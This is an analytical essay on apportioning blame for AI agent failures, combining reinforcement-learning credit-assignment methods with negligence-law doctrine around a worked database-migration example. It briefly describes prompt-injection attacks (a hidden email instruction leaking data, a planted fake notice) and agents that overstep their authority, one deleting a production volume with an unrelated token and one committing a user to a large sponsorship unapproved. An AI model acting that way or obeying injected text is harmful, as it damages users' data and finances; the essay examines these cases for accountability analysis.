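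An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), instead divides up the gap between a team's expected return and what it could have achieved. This measures how well the agents generally behave rather than who caused a particular loss, so a team can deserve blame even if it was lucky and may deserve none if it was unlucky. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) returns to single outcomes and separates the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' actions from a part specific to the state of the environment. If one agent skips a backup and a second starts the migration without checking for one, the first part measures how much of the harm from the skipped backup passed through the second agent's choice.

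All these methods need much more computation as runs grow longer, because the number of combinations of actions to test multiplies with every step. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use a tree search to look for the causes without trying every combination. The search still needs a causal model of the environment and the agents, which investigators of a real incident rarely have.

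## Splitting a result into choice and chance

A counterfactual test can show that a backup would have cut the owner's loss from 100 to 1, but not how much of the loss came from the agent's decision and how much from the outage. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from the rewards their actions bring, have worked out ways to make this division exactly. They mainly wanted to speed up training, which is slow when the effects of luck are attributed to the program's actions, but the same arithmetic works in a postmortem.

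### Return, value and advantage

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with losses counted as negative. (Many papers give later rewards less weight, but the migration case is too short for that to matter.) The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that point on under the policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two:

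A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If nothing in the environment is random, the agent's advantages explain the whole gap between the starting value and the return. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) extends this to environments with chance by adding an imaginary player, nature. The agent picks action a in state s, and nature then picks the next state, s′, according to the environment's probabilities.

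Nature's moves have advantages too. Before nature moves, the run is worth the average of V over all the states that might come next. Afterwards it is worth V(s′). Nature's advantage is the change:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − average of V over the possible next states

B is negative when the agent is unlucky and averages zero over nature's possible moves. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus that same average, the average cancels when we add the two advantages:

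A(s, a) + B(s, a, s′) = reward + V(s′) − V(s)

If we add this up over a whole run, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the rewards and the starting value remain, because nothing is left to gain or lose at the end. Rearranging gives

return = starting value + sum of the agent's advantages + sum of nature's advantages

Pan and Schölkopf call the agent's part skill and nature's part luck. In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected return, so the difference in their results is all luck. The equation holds exactly for each run, so it can be used when there is only one failure to explain.

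### The migration case

Suppose the agent skips the backup in half of its runs. In version A, the risk of an outage is 2%. Skipping returns −2 on average and backing up returns −1, so the starting value is −1.5. Skipping has an advantage of −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5. The outage then changes the expected return from −2 to −100, so nature's advantage is −98. The same steps give the figures for version B, where the risk is 0.1%.

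| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.5 | −0.55 |
| Choice | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| Chance | −98 | −99.9 |
| Return | −100 | −100 |

The sign of the choice term leads to the right verdict in both versions, but its size indicates little about the loss. In A the term is only 0.5 out of 100, although a backup would have saved 99. The term measures how much worse skipping the backup was than the agent's average, before anyone knew whether there would be an outage. The 99 is what the backup was worth once the outage happened. The 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the agent was 0.5% responsible.

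The choice term is also the same whether or not the outage happens. When the agent skips the backup in A and nothing goes wrong, the terms are −1.5, −0.5 (choice) and +2 (chance), which add up to 0. A company that calculates these terms for all its runs can therefore find the mistake in the 98% of runs that ended well, which postmortems never cover. If the agent takes the backup and the outage happens, the chance term is zero, because the return is −1 with or without an outage.

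### When the error is a habit

The split depends on the policy used to compute the averages. If the agent in version A always skips the backup, the expected result of skipping equals the agent's average, so the choice term is zero.

| Comparison policy in version A | Starting value | Choice | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips half the time | −1.5 | −0.5 | −98 |
| Always skips | −2 | 0 | −98 |
| Always backs up | −1 | −1 | −98 |

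When an agent skips a backup, its choice term is −0.9 if it skips one backup in ten but only −0.1 if it skips nine in ten, so the error looks smaller the more often the agent makes it. Comparing the agent with a reference agent that always backs up restores the error to its full size of 1. With the same reference agent, the correct decision in version B gets a choice term of +0.9, so the stricter comparison does not make good decisions look bad.

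Comparing an agent with itself is useful in training because it shows which of the actions the agent tries work better than usual. Developers often train language-model agents by comparing several of an agent's own attempts at a task, but this also misses mistakes the agent makes in every attempt. A postmortem should compare the agent with a careful one, and someone has to decide how that careful agent would behave.

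The chance term also depends on the comparison if the agent can respond to the shock. Suppose that stopping at the first error message would save 40 of the 100 points, but the agent carries on. If the agent always skips backups and always carries on, a comparison with its own habits gives −2 for the starting value, −98 for chance and nothing for either decision. A reference agent that always backs up, and that would stop at an error if it ever had no backup, gives −1 for the starting value, −0.2 for skipping the backup, −58.8 for chance and −40 for carrying on. The first comparison therefore counted nearly 40 points of loss from the agent's poor response as chance.

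Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, found a similar effect in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They compared one perfect 13-step run with two policies. Every step got roughly the same credit when they compared the run with a policy that acts at random. When they compared it with a policy that takes the shortest route but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. The credit went to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the policy would have got wrong.

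### Using what hindsight reveals

Some training methods use information that becomes available only after a run, such as the fact that an unpredictable outage occurred. The usual methods make an action more likely if the return was above a baseline, normally the value V(s), and less likely if it was below. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly with a partner she has never met. The partner, Megan, turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Because the team seemed to have an even chance beforehand, the win reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes. If the baseline accounts for Megan's skill, a win was already likely, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

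The added information must be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent chose it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, if so, the new baseline doesn't bias training, and the estimated advantages are no noisier than they would be without the added information.

The outage in the migration case meets this condition because it is exogenous. Given an outage, an agent that skips half its backups expects the average of −100 and −1, which is −50.5, so skipping scores −49.5. Given no outage, it expects −0.5, and skipping scores +0.5. The average score for skipping is

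Version A: 0.02 × (−49.5) + 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.5

Version B: 0.001 × (−49.5) + 0.999 × 0.5 = +0.45

These are the choice terms from before, so over many runs the method trains the agent correctly. But on the one run that failed, skipping scores −49.5 in both versions, so the right decision in B looks as bad as the mistake in A. As in the replays, keeping the outage fixed tests whether the decision caused the failure, not whether it was a good decision. The score is therefore unsuitable for investigating a single failure.

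Hindsight information that depends on the agent's action can make any mistake look like bad luck. For example, the owner can lose the data only if the agent skipped the backup. Once we know the data was lost, the expected return is −100, so skipping the backup scores 0 and the whole loss looks like bad luck. Mesnard and colleagues compare the effect on training to learned helplessness, because the agent learns that nothing it does matters. Their program picks out useful hindsight information by itself, and they penalise it for keeping anything that helps a second network guess the action. In a test with almost no randomness, however, some information about the action still got through, and the program wrongly attributed part of its results to chance.

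The method did much better when luck was a large part of the result. In one game, an agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. The apples were worth either 1 or 10 each, chosen at random for each episode, which swamped the reward for the door. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, whereas the hindsight method quickly and consistently learned to open it.

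When the method scores an action, it counts everything the agent does later as chance. If an agent skips a backup and then handles the outage badly, the score for skipping the backup counts the bad handling as chance, so an investigator has to score the handling as a separate step.

### Replaying a run with other actions

Li and colleagues score all the actions in a run together, using Shapley values as Shah does. Their program replaces a random selection of the recorded actions with actions from a comparison policy and simulates the result. While the simulation is in the same state and takes the same action as the original run, the program reuses the recorded outcome. Otherwise it draws a new one. Each action's credit is its average effect on the return over many such selections. The credits add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every action replaced.

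Li and colleagues tested whether their method separates skill from luck in a game of 100 steps with two possible actions at each. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, and later actions have no effect on it. A good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only their own did both.

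The ordinary advantage correctly gives zero to the last action on the luck branch. It also gives zero to the first action, because the comparison policy in this test acts at random and gets 0.5 on average from either branch. This is arguably a problem with the comparison policy, since the skill branch is no better than the luck branch for an agent that chooses its last action at random.

Assigning credit correctly helped the agent learn only when the rewards were noisy. Without noise, several older methods did as well or better. When Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their program beat all the others, including the hindsight method. Two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, failed. Their program needed at most a quarter as many episodes, though each one took twice as much simulation. In another test, only the first of 100 actions mattered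 and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. Their program found the best policy in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. These are tiny artificial problems, and nobody has shown that the method works on anything like a language-model agent.

How the program redraws chance events would also cause problems after a real outage. Suppose the agent in version A takes a backup, the outage happens, and the comparison policy skips the backup half the time. If the simulator keeps the outage when it removes the backup, the backup gets a credit of 49.5. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a different action triggers a new draw, so the outage recurs only 2% of the time and the credit is 0.5. The true counterfactual credit is 49.5, because real outages do not depend on backups, although 0.5 is, by accident, the better measure of the decision. When the agent skips the backup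 and the outage happens, the rule gives −49.5 in both A and B, as the hindsight baseline does.

### Removing rewards the agent cannot affect

Developers can sometimes subtract luck from the rewards before training starts. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward for a faster commute. Most of the variation in its travel time comes from other people's traffic. They split the reward in two:

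reward = part that depends only on outside conditions + part that the agent can affect

Dietterich and colleagues prove that any policy that is best for the part of the reward the agent can affect is also best for the full reward, because the agent's actions cannot change the other part. If the developers do not know which conditions the agent can affect, an algorithm searches past data for the parts of the state that the agent's actions do not influence. It then predicts the reward from those parts, subtracts the prediction from the actual reward, and trains the agent on the remainder.

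They tried this on a simulator built from five days of data from a 105-cell mobile network, where the number of users with slow connections depends heavily on how many people are online. With the outside part removed from the reward, the agent finished learning in 165 steps. With the full reward, it had made 73% of that improvement by step 165 and needed 90 more steps to catch up.

Subtraction can also make learning slower. It reduces the noise only if

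variance of the outside part > −2 × covariance of the two parts

The condition fails when the two parts tend to move strongly in opposite directions, because they then partly cancel, and removing one leaves the other's variation without that offset. Dietterich and colleagues built such a case, with 0.235 on the left side of the condition and 0.388 on the right, and removing the true outside part slowed learning.

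This approach removes little of the luck in the migration case. If the provider charged every customer 5 after an outage, the method would correctly remove that charge. But the main loss depends on both the outage and whether the agent made a backup. For the agent that skips the backup half the time, the average result of an outage is −50.5. Subtracting that average leaves −49.5 for skipping in both versions.

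### Luck-adjusted scores in poker

Poker researchers have the most experience with removing luck from results, because identifying even a clear winner can take tens of thousands of hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

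*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a scoring method that gets more information from each poker hand. Whenever the dealer turns a card, the method estimates the value of the new position and the average value over all the cards that could have come up. It subtracts the difference from the player's winnings to remove the estimated effect of luck in the deal. An older method, MIVAT, makes only this correction. AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, since good players bluff at random and some bluffs come at lucky moments. It also averages over the other private cards that player might have held.

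The corrections average zero for any fixed way of estimating values, so a player cannot raise its long-run score by playing to suit the method. Poor estimates only remove less of the noise. Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation of the result per hand fell from 26.0 chips to 21.3 with MIVAT and 8.1 with AIVAT. The number of hands needed for a given precision rises with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many as the raw results do. In a miniature form of poker, where the value estimates were almost perfect, the standard deviation fell by 99.8%. It fell by 48–75% when one player called and raised at random, because the estimates fitted its play less well.

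Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that the method made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 unadjusted ones. It can also reverse the apparent result of a match. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the program Pluribus lost chips overall in an experiment against professionals, but its AIVAT-adjusted results showed superhuman play.

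The same adjustment would be very useful for migrations. In version A, the results of skipping have a standard deviation of 14, so it would take nearly 800 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to half of the true difference of 1 between skipping and backing up. Subtracting the chance term gives every run in which the agent skips a score of −2, with or without an outage, and every run in which it backs up a score of −1, so one run is enough to compare them. This score also avoids the problem of habitual errors, because it doesn't depend on how often the agent skips.

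A postmortem should correct only for events outside the agent, so AIVAT's correction for a player's own random choices would be wrong there. For an agent that skips half its backups at random, AIVAT would also subtract the choice term of −0.5 and score every run at −1.5. That score measures the policy as a whole well, but it treats the decision to skip a backup as bad luck.

The value estimates also have to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this by tuning the estimates to the published Pluribus hands. With one set of estimates, every player appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, even though one player's winnings are another's losses and a win rate of 0.1 is immense. With other sets, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost. An investigator who estimates the risk of an outage after seeing the damage can shift blame between the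 agent and chance just as easily. Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, though this might bias the scores.

### What the methods need to know

| Method | What it needs to know about the environment |
|---|---|
| Skill and luck terms | The probability of each possible next state |
| Hindsight baseline | Many recorded runs, with facts that do not depend on the action |
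| Shapley replay | A simulator that can return to earlier states, with independent randomness at each step |
| Exogenous-reward removal | Which conditions the agent cannot affect, or enough data to find out |
| AIVAT | The odds of every chance event it corrects for, at least one player's strategy and a value estimate |

In poker, the odds can be calculated from the deck, but in most other environments someone has to estimate them. Pan and Schölkopf trained a neural network to estimate them in five simplified Atari games. In the games with random events, agents that learned with both the skill and luck terms did better than agents that used only the skill term. The extra network required more computation and had more settings to tune. It could learn the odds because the agents played for 10 million frames. A company investigating an outage may have only a few earlier outages to learn from.

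The verdict is very sensitive to the estimated probability of an outage, p. For an agent that skips half its backups, the choice term for skipping is 0.5 − 50p, which is positive when p is below 1% and negative when it is above. If an investigator puts the risk in version B at 2% instead of 0.1%, they will judge a correct decision to be a mistake, even though the chance term barely changes, from −99.9 to −98.

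The probability also depends on what the state includes. If the state in version A leaves out the status page, the risk falls to the 0.2% worked out earlier and skipping gets a choice term of about +0.4, so the agent's failure to look at the page doesn't count as a misjudgment.

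## Reasonable foreseeability in negligence law

Any estimate of how much an agent's choice contributed to a loss depends on what the agent ought to have known, and courts have decided such questions for more than a century. Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In the United States, a claimant must establish five elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and an injury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that courts consider foreseeability when assessing duty, breach and proximate cause.

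### From duty to proximate cause

At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the defendant had an obligation to be careful towards someone in the claimant's position. The best-known case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway guards helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train and knocked the parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the far end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen that dropping a small parcel would endanger a person so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. William Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, where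 a jury can consider it.

American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability should be considered at the duty stage of a negligence case. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that stage, but Abungu reports that most states still treat it as relevant.

At the breach stage, a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. Jurors consider how likely harm was, how serious it might be and what precautions were available. They judge this from the standpoint of a reasonable person who knew what the defendant knew or should have known. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because both exposed other people to the same dangers. Breach is the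 legal idea closest to a misjudgment, since both depend on the choice rather than the result.

Courts normally use the but-for test for factual cause, but they sometimes relax it when the claimant can't get the evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) suggests going further when victims can't tell whose AI harmed them, and dividing the damages among companies by market share. Courts have been reluctant to do this outside cases about the drug DES, whose makers sold an identical product. Competing AI models are less alike, and an agent usually leaves a log that identifies the model.

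Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. A careless act can have consequences for decades, but courts usually hold the defendant responsible only for the same general kind of harm that was foreseeable. A claim can fail at this stage because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, or because the defendant had no reason to consider the victim.

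### Hand's formula

The American judge Learned Hand proposed the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor adjusted mooring lines, and a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge below the waterline, and the barge sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

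Hand's answer depended on three quantities: the probability P of an accident, the loss L it would cause, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand concluded, without assigning any numbers, that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges.

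The migration case has the figures that Hand lacked. The burden of a backup is 1, so skipping it was a breach in version A, where the expected loss is 2, but not in version B, where the expected loss is 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness leaves out this direct comparison of burden and risk. Strictly, the burden should be compared with only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent, which makes a difference if backups are unreliable.

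| Situation | Burden | Expected loss averted | Careless to skip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Version B | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Version A, but only 40% of backups work | 1 | 0.8 | No |

The probability in the formula is the one a reasonable person would have used, not necessarily the defendant's own. Hand had already dealt with this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a gale off the American east coast. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The agent that never opens the status page in version A is in the same position as the tugs. Not knowing about the maintenance notice doesn't excuse its failure, even if every other agent on the market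 also failed to look.

Some scholars reject this kind of arithmetic for physical harm. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues that avoiding injury takes priority over providing benefits, and that American safety law often requires more precaution than is efficient. The objection has little force in the migration case, where the same owner pays for the backup and suffers the loss, but it is much stronger when a company saves money by skipping a precaution and a stranger gets hurt.

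### Which harms count

The leading English-law cases on the type of harm arose from a single fire. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and the wharf's manager stopped the work until he was satisfied the oil would not burn. Two days later, molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships.

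The wharf's owners sued first, and the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire. It rejected an older rule that made careless people liable for every direct consequence of their actions. The crew could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire damage was a different kind of harm.

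The owners of the two ships then brought their own claim with different evidence, and in 1966 they won. This time the Privy Council accepted that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire. A reasonable person may ignore a small risk if there is a good reason to, such as the expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have been easy and the discharge was illegal and wasted oil. Hand's formula gives the same answer, because even a very small risk justifies a precaution that imposes almost no burden.

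The two courts disagreed about whether the fire was foreseeable, partly because the claimants had different things to prove. If the wharf's owners had argued that the fire was foreseeable, the defendants could have replied that the owners were careless to keep welding, and under local law at the time any carelessness by the owners would have defeated their claim. A company that writes a postmortem on its own agent has similar reasons to emphasise some facts over others, so someone else reviewing the same trajectory might reach a different finding about what was foreseeable.

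In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered a foreseeable injury that happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took a lamp inside, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys, who was eight. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burned, and the Lords held that this was enough for liability.

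A year later, England's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on facts that look much the same. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Nobody was splashed, but a minute or two later the cover reacted chemically in the heat, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. He lost his case because the court treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash. He too had suffered burns from a foreseeable source of burns, but the judges described the accident by its mechanism, whereas the judges in *Hughes* had described theirs by the injury.

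### Later events and other people's crimes

An intervening cause is an event that comes after the defendant's careless act and helps produce the harm. If it is extraordinary enough, courts call it a superseding cause, and the defendant is no longer liable. The outage in the migration case is an intervening cause, but it does not supersede the agent's mistake in version A, because the risk of an outage is what made skipping the backup a mistake.

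In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), New York's highest court applied this reasoning to a stranger accident. A contractor had protected a roadside excavation with a flimsy barrier. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove through the barrier and hit a worker, who was then covered in burning enamel from a kettle on the site. The court held that the driver's negligence did not excuse the contractor. A proper barrier would have guarded against a car entering the site, so it didn't matter why the car left the road.

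The same principle applies to crimes. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable when an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway of her building. The landlord knew that such attacks were increasing and had let the building's security decline. But courts do not hold everyone liable for crimes that are foreseeable in a general way. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence, although some buyers will certainly drive badly. Judges often decide such cases at the duty stage, to protect ordinary, useful business from endless claims.

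For AI agents, the most important foreseeable crime is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the agent will read. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) lists it with misalignment, hallucination and error as a way an agent can depart from its user's instructions. He argues that nobody may be responsible for some of an agent's crimes, because neither users nor developers can predict what it will do. In negligence, though, a developer would need to show more than that it could not predict the particular attack. Attacks like EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made an AI office assistant reveal confidential data, have made the general danger well known. A developer that lets an agent read strangers' emails and send out private files is in much the same position as the landlord in *Kline*.

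Suppose that in version A an attacker plants a message saying the maintenance is cancelled, and the agent reads it and skips the backup. If the message was on a forum where anyone can post, a careful agent would have checked it against the provider's own page, so the crime excuses neither the agent nor a developer who never trained it to check. If the attacker instead broke into the provider's official status page, which had never been breached before, the crime is close to an unforeseeable shock, because a careful agent would have been deceived too.

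### How broadly to describe the event

Almost any harm is foreseeable when described broadly enough and unforeseeable when described in full detail. Before April 2026, anyone in the software business could have predicted that a coding agent would eventually delete the wrong data, but nobody could have predicted that one would take a token for managing web domains from an unrelated file and use it to delete PocketOS's production volume. Claimants therefore describe events broadly and defendants describe them narrowly, and the choice of description can decide the case.

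One way to choose a description of the event is to start from the precaution the agent failed to take. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. An investigator can list the known dangers that the precaution would have guarded against and treat them as one event. A backup protects data from an outage whatever its cause, so the investigator doesn't need to ask whether the agent could have foreseen a burst pipe in the provider's data centre.

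This approach can change a verdict. Suppose that in version B the outage is one of twenty unrelated events that could destroy the data, including a disk failure and a bug in the migration script. Each has a probability of 0.1%, and a backup protects against all of them. No single event would justify a backup, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 2%, so the expected loss is about 2 and skipping the backup is careless. An agent that skips it and then loses the data to an outage can't be excused on the ground that outages are rare.

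A broad description does not always favour the claimant, however. It is nearly certain that something will go wrong, but preparing for everything that could go wrong is an enormous burden. Investigators have to use the same description for the probability and for the precaution. Combining the probability of any failure with the burden of guarding against just one would unfairly favour the claimant.

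Cases like *Doughty* remain difficult. More care with the cover would have prevented both a splash and the eruption, but nobody knew before the accident that an eruption was possible, so nobody could have listed it as a risk.

Most writers on AI liability prefer to describe foreseeable harm broadly. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. An AI system's exact errors may be unpredictable, but it is predictable that it will make some, and their likely effects follow from its job. A diagnostic tool will misread scans, and a driverless car will have collisions. His argument assumes that current systems are narrow, and he accepts that more autonomous ones might cause a kind of harm that nobody could foresee. That exception has quickly become important, because a single agent can now write code, negotiate with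 suppliers and administer a database. Herbosch's best reply is probably that an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, even if its job no longer does. For example, it is foreseeable that a general-purpose agent with permission to delete storage volumes may delete the wrong one.

Lior distinguishes misuse and ordinary malfunctions, which she thinks existing law can handle, from alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Nobody can predict which alignment failure will occur, but AI companies know that such failures happen and sell their products anyway. She concludes that courts should describe these failures broadly, because otherwise the companies could always escape liability. But a description as broad as "an AI system may pursue the wrong goal" covers every alignment failure. If courts accept it, foreseeability no longer excludes any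 of these failures, and the companies are close to being liable for every such accident. Lior could reply that a claimant would still have to prove a breach by identifying a precaution the company should have taken.

Gabriel Weil, as summarised by Abungu, makes a similar proposal for proximate cause. Under his proposal, a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. This is a more modest change, because by that stage the claimant has already shown that the developer was careless. Courts would still have to decide how broadly to define the general risk, and two courts could easily disagree about the same accident.

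### Who could have foreseen it

Other writers focus on whose foresight should count. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee what an AI system will do. People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies and experiences. They apply the same instincts to anything that talks like a person, including AI systems, where those instincts mislead them. One image classifier appeared to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow in the background of most of its wolf photographs. A system's creators could find such faults by testing, but they have little incentive to look for them or to publish what they find. Rane therefore wants responsibility to depend on what each party knew, or should have known, about the system's tendencies.

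One of her examples is a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. She writes that the jury found this unconvincing, but in August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, so it seems to have accepted much of the argument. Many people who deploy agents are also professionals, who know what an agent can do with an unrestricted password even if they know nothing about its training.

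A more serious objection is that a rule based on knowledge can give developers a reason not to look for dangers. A developer that tests its agent thoroughly creates a record of every danger it finds, and a claimant's lawyers can use that record in court. Extending the rule to what the developer should have known reduces this problem but does not remove it, because outsiders can't easily tell what a test would have found. Rane proposes that regulators require testing and disclosure before a system reaches the public.

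Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from the unpredictability of their agents, because they chose it. Engineers specify a component by its inputs and outputs and leave out other details. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, doesn't consider where the beans come from. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices. In his view, developers make one when they build large neural networks and train them by reinforcement learning, giving up transparency and control for better performance.

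Abungu wants the law to change mainly at the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. In states such as New York, judges look closely at the facts to decide whether the defendant owed a duty. If a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moved a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient died, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this precise error, and the claim might fail immediately. Under his proposal, the court would ask only whether the agent had injured someone through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. If so, the developer owed a duty, and a jury would consider breach and proximate cause as usual.

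Abungu anticipates the objection that opacity is inherent in these systems, and replies that developers could choose simpler and more transparent models. They could for some tasks, but a decision tree cannot migrate a database or refactor a program. For most agents, the only alternative was not to build them. If building an agent is enough to make its developer responsible, the argument supports liability for every injury the agent causes, which is more than Abungu proposes. His reform may also only postpone the dispute, since the developer can still argue to the jury at the proximate cause stage that the error was unforeseeable. He would probably still consider that progress, because the claimant would by then have had a chance to obtain the developer's records and show them to a jury.

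### Dividing the loss

Several parties usually contribute to an agent's failure, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, objects that broad foreseeability does not help divide the loss among them. If they could all foresee that agents sometimes go wrong, they may all owe a duty of care, but that does not establish what share each should pay.

Yao's first example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would have a court check the log for answers to four questions about the harmful step. Had the user set an overall goal? Did a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did the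 agent do something irreversible, legally binding or otherwise high-risk without asking for confirmation?

In this example, the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal, but he never approved it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method. Liability would then tend to fall on whoever let the agent agree to payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. If the man had knowingly authorized the agent to sign contracts, he would bear part of the loss.

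The best reply to Yao is that foreseeability can help divide a loss if courts apply it to each party separately. PocketOS, Railway and the agent could each have foreseen a different danger and taken a different precaution, and a court can compare how careless each was. Most American states already let juries divide fault by percentage.

A log also shows only part of what a court needs. It would show that the agent in version A never opened the status page, but not what the page contained or how easy it would have been to read. Courts would therefore do best to use logs and the foreseeability test together. Yao does address the problem that a developer usually controls the log. If records are missing or selective, a court could assume the missing material would have hurt the developer's case, or make the developer prove it was careful.

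### Negligence or strict liability

Many scholars would avoid these disputes by making AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm their systems cause whether or not they were careless. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, mostly because general-purpose models bring large benefits that their developers are never paid for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would have good reason to make its model a worse teacher. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was unreasonable to release the model as it was.

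Negligence leaves victims to bear the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. In version B, the owner loses 100 and gets no compensation. Strict liability would make the developer pay, but it would not give the developer a reason to take the backup, which would cost 1 per migration and save only 0.1 on average in compensation. In this case, the choice between the two rules determines who bears the loss and perhaps how many migrations the developer offers to perform, but not what a careful agent should do. A company that has to pay for an agent's failure therefore can't infer from the payment that the agent misjudged.

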